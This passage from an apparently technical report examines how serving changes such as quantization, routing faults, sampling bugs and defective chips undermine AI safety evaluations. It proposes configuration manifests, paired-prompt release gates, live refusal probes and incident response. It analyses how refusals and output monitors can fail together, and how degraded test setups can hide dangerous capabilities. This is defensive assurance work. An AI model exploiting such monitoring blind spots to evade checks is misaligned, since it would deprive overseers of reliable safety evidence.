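To save time, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with a little random sampling and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions always had the same result. Those questions accounted for only 11% of the changes that the FP8 cache caused. Dropping them works well for repeated checks on quantization but is riskier for safety evaluations. It would remove prompts that the model always refuses, and a serious fault such as a missing chat template could stop the model from refusing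 them.

### How long tasks add exposure

An agent may make dozens of requests to finish one task. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, the chance that a task of 50 requests meets the fault at least once is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of tasks meet it, but those send all 50 requests to the faulty server.

Which pattern is worse depends on how the harm occurs. Suppose one unsafe reply is enough to cause harm, and servers give unsafe replies at the rates assumed above, 0.1% of requests on good servers and 5% on faulty ones. Without the fault, 4.9% of tasks would include at least one unsafe reply. The fault raises this to 6.7% with independent routing and 5.6% with sticky routing. Sticky routing harms fewer tasks, but a task on the faulty server has a 92% chance of at least one unsafe reply.

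If harm requires several failures in a row, sticky routing is far worse than independent routing. Suppose a dangerous action requires two successive safety checks to fail, and both fail only on the faulty server. With independent routing, the chance is 0.8% × 0.8%, or about one in 16,000. With sticky routing it is 0.8%, which is 125 times as high. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the more general point that the average success rate at each step doesn't limit the risk of a whole task if a hidden factor makes the steps succeed or fail together.

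They also show that the risk depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In their example, a dangerous task has four milestones. Evaluators start the agent ten times from just before each milestone, and all 40 attempts fail. If the agent must start over after every failure in deployment, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts (each try at a single milestone counts as one). If the agent keeps its progress, the results support the same claim for only 10 attempts. An operator who adds a way to save progress could therefore invalidate the safety claim without changing the model's success rate at any step.

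### Which safety claims survive which changes

The table ranks five common claims from most to least robust. The ranking is a judgement based on this arithmetic and the flip rates measured in the earlier experiments, and new measurements could change it.

| Claim | Rounding and batching | Quantization or new settings | Fault on 0.8% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses 95% of harmful prompts" | Holds | Needs a new test | Holds to within 0.8 points |
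| "The model can't do this dangerous task" | Usually holds | Holds if the change weakens the model | Usually holds |
| "The monitor catches 95% of misuse" | Holds on average, but single verdicts change | Needs a new test | Holds on average, but may fail together with refusals |
| "No unsafe output in 3,000 trials" | A rerun may not be clean | Needs a new test | The upper bound rises from 0.1% to as much as 0.9% |
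| "Catastrophic output is rarer than one in a million" | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

An average refusal rate is the sturdiest claim for the same reason that it hides so many flips: changes in opposite directions cancel.

Capability ceilings, which are claims about the most a model can do, are unusual because the main risk comes from faults in the test setup. The claim stays true if the deployed serving stack makes the model weaker, but a degraded test stack can make a capable model look harmless. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. A spot check in a serving program other than vLLM showed a much smaller drop, which suggests a bug in vLLM. The team also left out one maths benchmark because a parsing mismatch gave even the original model a score near zero. Anyone who took such scores as a ceiling would badly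 underestimate the model, and a routine software fix could restore the missing ability after release.

Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's can underestimate how many harmful requests get through, which is a bigger weakness for monitors than the changed verdicts described earlier. Suppose refusals fail 1% of the time and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. If the two are independent, 0.05% of harmful requests get through. But if each fails half the time on a faulty path that carries 0.8% of the traffic, the overall rate is about 0.25%, five times the estimate.

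A test record with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single failure ends it. A failure that testers can reproduce is stronger evidence, because it proves that the model can produce the output on at least one configuration. Kaur notes that a clean record provides almost no evidence about whether some other method could elicit the same output.

Claims about very rare catastrophes are the hardest to support, even before deployment. By Kaur's calculation, it takes about 139,000 prompts with no harmful response to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000. Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. It might take thousands of fixed prompts to match that. But the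 calculation depends on how often a campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, which developers rarely publish.

Neither kind of test covers a path it never reached. If one request in 10,000 hit a fault that made 5% of the affected replies catastrophic, the fault alone would cause five catastrophic replies per million requests. A claim of fewer than one per million would then be false, however well the tested configuration had performed.

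## Assurance practices: from release check to incident response

An operator can make a passed safety evaluation apply to more of its traffic by serving more requests on the tested configuration, or by testing more of the configurations it serves. Either way, it has to know exactly what it tested, then compare each deployed configuration with the tested one, retest after changes, monitor the live service and respond to faults. Companies and official bodies have published practices for some of these steps, but mostly for capabilities and output quality. The other steps are proposals based on the experiments and incidents described so far.

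### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers, according to the European Commission. The Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

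Signatories of the Code recognise that a risk assessment should cover the reasonably foreseeable surrounding software and computing resources available at inference time, because these can affect how well safety measures work. Their evaluations must match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the same tools. To help show that a test is relevant, they can document how its environment differs from the real one. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold.

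The Code does not mention kernels, number formats or quantization. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the safety case, the provider must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. A move to 8-bit weights counts as such a change if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe it does, but a provider that never measured refusals might have no such grounds. The lighter rules for "similarly safe" models, which need no independent external evaluation, have a similar gap. These models must score no higher than a safe reference model on light benchmarks, and the provider must know of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. A quantized copy that refuses less often could meet both conditions if nobody had tested its refusals.

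*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a model as its architecture and parameters. It leaves out components such as the classifiers that check a model's output, because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. In January 2026, NIST opened for comment a separate voluntary draft on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

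Guidance from NAAIMES, whose members include the US and the UK, addresses the serving stack more directly. It advises testers to match real use as far as practical, record whether safeguards were on, and compare early results with the developer's published scores in case the provider is serving a degraded model. This comparison could expose a broken chat template, but it would miss answer flips that cancel out in the overall score.

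Developers disclose some differences themselves, as OpenAI does for the reasoning settings and safeguards in its safety tests.

| Step | Documented practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration | NAAIMES asks for the model version, provider, settings and known serving details | A complete manifest with its own ID |
| Compare deployed configurations | Anthropic has equivalence standards across chip types, and Kadadekar pairs safety and capability prompts | Paired safety tests with limits set in advance |
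| Retest after changes | The Code requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that the provider chooses | A fixed test for each kind of change to the stack |
| Monitor the service | Anthropic planned continuous quality tests in production, and Mitra and colleagues describe chip screening | Safety probes for every server, an ID on every request, and filters on separate hardware |
| Respond to faults | Anthropic reversed faulty changes and published a postmortem | Safety tests on a preserved faulty server, and a written decision on earlier evaluations |

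### A manifest for the tested configuration

Published results often omit basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases, and it is hard to work out why without the settings.

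A manifest would be a file that lists everything in the serving stack that can change a reply.

| Entry | Problem it would help to find |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file (a short code that changes if the file does) | A quantized copy under the original model's name |
| Number formats of weights, activations and KV cache | A cache setting that leaves the weight file unchanged |
| Versions and settings of kernels, drivers and compiler | A mismatch in precision, as in Claude's sampler |
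| Sampling code, default settings and order of filters | Two programs that treat the same top-p differently |
| Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and system message | A missing marker, as with Kimi K2 |
| Chip type and number of chips per copy | A model tested on four GPUs and served on eight |
| Batch limits, cache reuse and speculative decoding | A fault that appears only under load |
| Filters and other safeguards, on or off | A score from a setup that users never get |

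The serving software should write this file automatically when it starts. Reuel and colleagues note that forms people have to fill in by hand have not been widely adopted. People also tend to leave out defaults they never chose. According to Anthropic, the precision mismatch in Claude came from a compiler option that is on by default. A list of the settings engineers had changed would not have included it.

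A hash of the whole manifest can serve as a configuration ID. OpenAI gives its customers a similar identifier, the system fingerprint, but they can't see which settings it represents. Publishing the manifest could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, so a developer could publish only the ID and show the full manifest to regulators and outside evaluators.

### Comparing each deployed combination

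Anthropic holds its versions of Claude for different chips to "strict equivalence standards", but has not published the thresholds. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact stack that users get, including its batch setting and kernels. Combining the two ideas gives a three-stage check.

The first stage uses a method such as DiFR to compare tokens or logits with those from a trusted copy of the model. This check is automatic, takes few resources, and can find a broken implementation before anyone writes a safety prompt.

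The second stage runs the same prompts on the tested and deployed configurations. A general set of harmful prompts measures the overall change in refusals. A borderline set makes small changes easier to see. Testers can build it by sampling each candidate prompt 20 times on the tested configuration and keeping those it refuses only some of the time. A critical set covers the requests where a single harmful answer would be most serious. Harmless prompts and capability questions act as controls. They help show whether the deployed configuration damages everything equally or only refusals, since the two kinds of damage have different causes.

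In the third stage, people read every pair of replies whose label changed, without knowing which configuration produced which reply. They also read a random sample of the pairs whose label stayed the same, to catch changes the automatic scorer missed.

All of this should happen under realistic load. Z.ai's cache faults appeared only when engineers simulated busy traffic, and Claude's top-k bug depended on the batch size. If time is short, Kadadekar suggests checking quantization first, then batching, then the effect of particular neighbouring requests.

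### Which changes trigger which tests

The Code lets providers define trigger points by time, user access or inference compute, among other things. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The table extends this approach to the rest of the stack.

| Change | Minimum test before full release |
|---|---|
| Further training, including quantization that fine-tunes the model | A new safety evaluation |
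| Number format of weights, activations or cache | All three stages, with every prompt set |
| Chip type, chips per copy, kernels or compiler | Token comparison in the same number format, then borderline prompts |
| Sampling code | Comparison with an exact sampler at production batch sizes, then critical prompts |
| Default sampling or reasoning settings | General and critical prompts at the new settings |
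| Chat template, system message or handling of old context | Comparison of the exact tokens the model receives, then general and harmless prompts |
| Router, load balancing or batch limits | Test prompts sent through the router and to every server pool |
| No known change for a month | Borderline prompts |

The last row is there because operators don't always know what has changed. The August 2025 routing change at Anthropic seemed routine, and a supplier can update a driver or library without considering how it might affect refusals.

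### A worked release gate

Suppose a developer has tested a model with BF16 weights on one chip type and wants to serve it with FP8 weights on another. The numbers below are illustrative. A real developer would set its own before seeing any results, based on how much extra risk it could accept.

| Test | Sample | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Token comparison | 10,000 tokens | Average and extreme scores stay within the range of known correct setups |
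| General harmful prompts | 3,000 pairs | The 95% interval rules out a net loss of 1 point or more in refusals |
| Borderline prompts | 500 pairs | There is no significant shift towards answering |
| Critical prompts | 300, with ten replies each | Reviewers confirm no harmful reply |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 pairs | The 95% interval rules out a rise of 2 points or more in refusals |
| Capability questions | 1,000 pairs | The 95% interval rules out a loss of 2 points or more in accuracy |

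FP8 weights differ from BF16 weights by design, so the token comparison needs a trusted copy of the FP8 model as its reference. The comparison shows whether the new chip runs the FP8 model correctly, and the paired prompts test whether that model is safe enough.

If 3% of results on the general set change, 90 prompts get a different label. The standard error of the net change is then

√90 / 3,000 ≈ 0.32 percentage points

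and the 95% interval extends 0.62 points on either side of the measured change. If 50 of the 90 results get worse and 40 get better, the net loss is 0.33 points and the interval ends at 0.95, so the configuration passes. If 51 get worse and 39 better, the interval ends at 1.02 and it fails. A configuration that is really as safe as the original would pass this test about 88% of the time. One that really loses a full point would pass about 2% of the time.

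The share of results that change could be much higher than 3%, and for one FP8 model described earlier it was 8.7%. At that rate, the interval would extend more than one percentage point each way, so even a perfectly balanced set of changes would fail. The developer would need about 6,800 prompts. A pilot run of 500 prompts gives a rough estimate of the share in advance.

About 1,000 of the general prompts should be in languages other than English, because quantization damaged refusals most in Korean and Arabic. A separate analysis of these prompts can reliably detect a loss of about 1.5 points. All these figures hold only if the prompts are independent, so 3,000 small variations on a few templates would not be enough.

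If 100 of the 500 borderline prompts change, 61 or more would shift towards answering by chance less than 2% of the time, so a result of 61 would fail. The developer should report this set separately, because its flip rate is a poor guide to typical traffic.

The developer runs the paired sets at temperature zero so that random sampling doesn't hide the effect of the new configuration. The critical prompts run at the most permissive settings users can choose. If none of the 300 produces a harmful reply in ten tries, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar prompts would do so in ten tries.

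The developer should also run the general set again on the original configuration, to measure how many labels change when the configuration stays the same. That brings the total to about 17,000 replies. At 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the replies would cost $85, or perhaps ten times that for a model that reasons at length.

Human review takes more time. In Kadadekar's study, only 27% of flagged changes were real. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 330 flagged pairs to find 90 real changes on the general set. Two reviewers who each spent two minutes on a pair would need 22 hours in total. Checking another 300 pairs that the scorer marked as unchanged would take 20 more hours. If the scorer had missed changes in 1% of such pairs, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

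When a configuration fails, the developer can run the BF16 weights on the new chip. If they pass, quantization is the likely cause, and using finer scales or keeping a few layers in 16 bits may fix the problem. If they fail too, the new chip's software is the more likely cause. The next attempt needs fresh prompts, and the developer should count its attempts, because a configuration that really loses a full point has an 18% chance of passing the general test at least once in ten tries.

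A configuration that passes can go to a small share of users first, as in Anthropic's canary releases. The canary servers should handle batches as large as those in normal production, or faults that depend on batch size may not appear.

### Monitoring the live service

The provider should record the configuration ID, server and time of every request. If each record takes 100 bytes, a service with 100 million requests a day would store about 18 terabytes in five years, which is small for a company of that size. Recording should start before anything goes wrong because, as Samwald and colleagues point out, information about the causes of a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it.

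Continuous tests of the live service should check that the model still refuses harmful prompts, and they should reach every server. Suppose a service runs 1,000 copies of a model and sends each one 20 harmful prompts a day that the tested configuration reliably refuses. If healthy copies give harmful replies 0.1% of the time, the service will produce about 20 a day, too many to treat each as a fault. If an alarm went off only when the same copy gave two or more harmful replies in a day, there would be a false alarm about once every five days. The alarm would almost certainly detect a copy that answered half the prompts on the first day. For a copy that answered 5% of them, it would take about ten days to reach a 95% chance of detection.

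These probes bypass the router, so the operator also needs to send some through the public entrance.

Chip screening is already routine at large companies. Mitra and colleagues report that Google tests machines for a few days after installation, then keeps testing them in service during idle time, without visible downtime. Finding a defective machine later costs more. Google promptly removes chips it has identified as defective, but experts can take several months to prove that a chip is defective.

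An operator should therefore quarantine a chip as soon as it suspects a fault. When a model runs on several chips, it can be hard to tell which one is faulty, so the operator should take the whole group out of service until replay on healthy hardware clears the others. If a fleet of 100,000 accelerators had 100 suspects at once, each in a different group of eight, quarantining those groups would idle 0.8% of the fleet.

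Filters that check requests and replies give some protection against a fault that nobody has found yet, and the Code lists them among its examples of safety measures. They work best if they run on different servers, with different software, from the model they check. In the example from the previous section, refusals and the monitor both failed half the time on a faulty path that carried 0.8% of traffic, and 0.25% of harmful requests got through. If the monitor ran elsewhere and still missed only 5% of failures, the share would be

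0.992 × 1% × 5% + 0.008 × 50% × 5% ≈ 0.07%

An activation probe can't be separated in this way, because it reads numbers that the faulty chip computed. A separate filter that reads the text is a useful backup.

### After a fault

The operator should first move users away from the faulty configuration, usually by reversing the change. It should also keep one faulty server running, cut off from users, because nobody can measure how the fault affected refusals once every server has the fix. If the fault is in a chip, the operator has to keep that chip, because a copy of the software won't reproduce the defect.

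Staff can then use the configuration log to identify which requests took the faulty path, and run the general and critical prompts on the preserved server. If the fault affected 0.8% of traffic and there is no safety test, the operator can only assume that every harmful request on that path might have succeeded, which would raise the overall failure rate by as much as 0.8 percentage points. If 300 harmful prompts on the faulty server produce no harmful replies, the failure rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence, so the fault added less than 0.008 percentage points.

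The operator should write down whether each earlier evaluation still stands, and the answer depends on when and where the fault occurred:

- If it affected only the live service, the evaluation still describes the tested configuration but not the affected requests.
- If it affected the test servers, the evaluation needs a rerun. This is especially urgent for claims that a model can't do something dangerous, because the fault may have hidden the ability.
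- If it affected both from the start, the score describes the faulty model, and the repaired one is untested.

A fix is also a change, so it should go through the tests for that type of change. When Anthropic rewrote Claude's sampling code to correct one problem, it removed a workaround and exposed a worse problem.

If the model contributed to serious harm, the Code sets deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office. A provider has two days after learning of the model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report doesn't need a full analysis of the cause, which is realistic for serving faults, since Anthropic took about a month to fix its routing error. The provider gives the full analysis in a final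 report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps its records for at least five years.

Many serving faults would cause no harm on that scale, or none that anyone could trace to them. The Code may still require an updated risk report if the fault undermines the safety case, but it would not require a public account. Anthropic's postmortem is a good model for voluntary disclosure because it gives dates, affected models and shares of traffic. A fuller postmortem would also give the results of safety tests on the faulty path, or state that there were none.

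### Costs and objections

Batch-invariant kernels can double latency, but none of these steps requires them for ordinary traffic. An operator can reserve them for reproducing suspicious replies and accept normal rounding elsewhere. The checks that do run on live traffic add much less overhead. Cloudflare's cache check, for example, reduced throughput by less than 1%.

Privacy is a harder problem. A configuration log contains no conversations, but it can show when someone used the service, so the operator should limit access to it and avoid storing names. Staff may also need to read bad replies to understand a fault, and Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its investigation by limiting this access. An automatic classifier could count harmful replies on the faulty path without showing them to anyone, and the probes provide examples that involve no user. The probes won't reproduce every fault,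 so some investigations will still depend on users agreeing to share their conversations.

The number of configurations grows quickly. Three chip types, two weight formats, two cache formats, three software versions and two templates make 72. At 42 hours of review each, the full gate would take about 3,000 hours. The operator could instead run the automatic token comparison on all 72 and the full gate only on the seven that differ from the tested configuration in a single respect, which would take about 290 hours. This would miss some faults that appear only when two conditions combine. The operator can also reduce the number of configurations by retiring some, as OpenAI did when it removed feature flags from Codex, and can set the router to block any configuration ID that has no passed check.

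Safety tests are noisy, but they can still act as a gate. Paired prompts, repeat runs and human review remove much of the noise, and better statistics can help with the rest. NIST used results from 22 frontier models to show that generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs) often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The gate will still sometimes reject a harmless change, and the developer will then have to retest. It also can't support claims about very rare failures, which need other evidence.

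A small company that hosts open models may lack both the staff to build these prompt sets and access to the developer's tested configuration. The developer could do most of the work for it. Moonshot AI already publishes checks of tool calls and sampling settings for companies that host Kimi, and a developer could add a paired refusal test with reference results from its own service. To avoid circulating the most dangerous prompts, the developer could publish only the borderline and harmless ones and run the critical set on the host's service on its own.
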